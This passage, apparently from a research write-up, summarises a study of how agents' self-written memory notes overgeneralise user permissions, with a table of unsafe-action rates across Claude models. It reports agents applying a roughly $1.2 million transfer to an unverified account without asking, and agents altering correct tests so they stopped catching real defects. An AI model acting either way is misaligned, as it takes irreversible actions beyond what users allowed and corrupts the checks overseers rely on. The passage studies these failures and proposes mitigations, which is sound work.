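Advice can be right when an observer gives it and wrong later. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with notes that agents write for themselves to use in later sessions. In one set of experiments, users told agents not to ask for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which they should have asked the user or run a check first.

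After one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user didn't want to confirm actions. In a later session, a user asked it to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the settings without comment in all ten runs with the note and in none of the runs without it.

The table shows the share of runs on 100 everyday tasks that included an unsafe action. In the middle column, the agent received a transcript of the original session instead of its note.

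| Agent's model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The notes tended to leave out the conditions that had made the instruction sensible. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. For most of these models, the full transcript did less harm than the note, probably because it showed that the permission concerned a minor chore. Careful wording isn't enough to prevent the problem, since notes with a relatively narrow scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

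The same thing happened with a repair procedure, which is closer to the advice an observer gives. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated tests and made notes on how to do it. They then worked on code with real defects and correct tests. In 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the tests so that they no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% of runs without notes. An observer's hint to update an outdated test could cause similar harm if it stayed in the agent's context after the repair.

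Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They didn't test these ideas or expiry. But agents that started without the note rarely acted unsafely, which gives some reason to expect expiry to work between sessions.

Expiry may work less well within a single run. A harness can delete advice after one response, as AdviSD's does, but any reasoning or edits based on the advice remain in the trajectory. To avoid losing good advice too soon, a harness could expire it after an event, such as the end of the repair, instead of after a fixed number of steps, but these studies tested neither approach.
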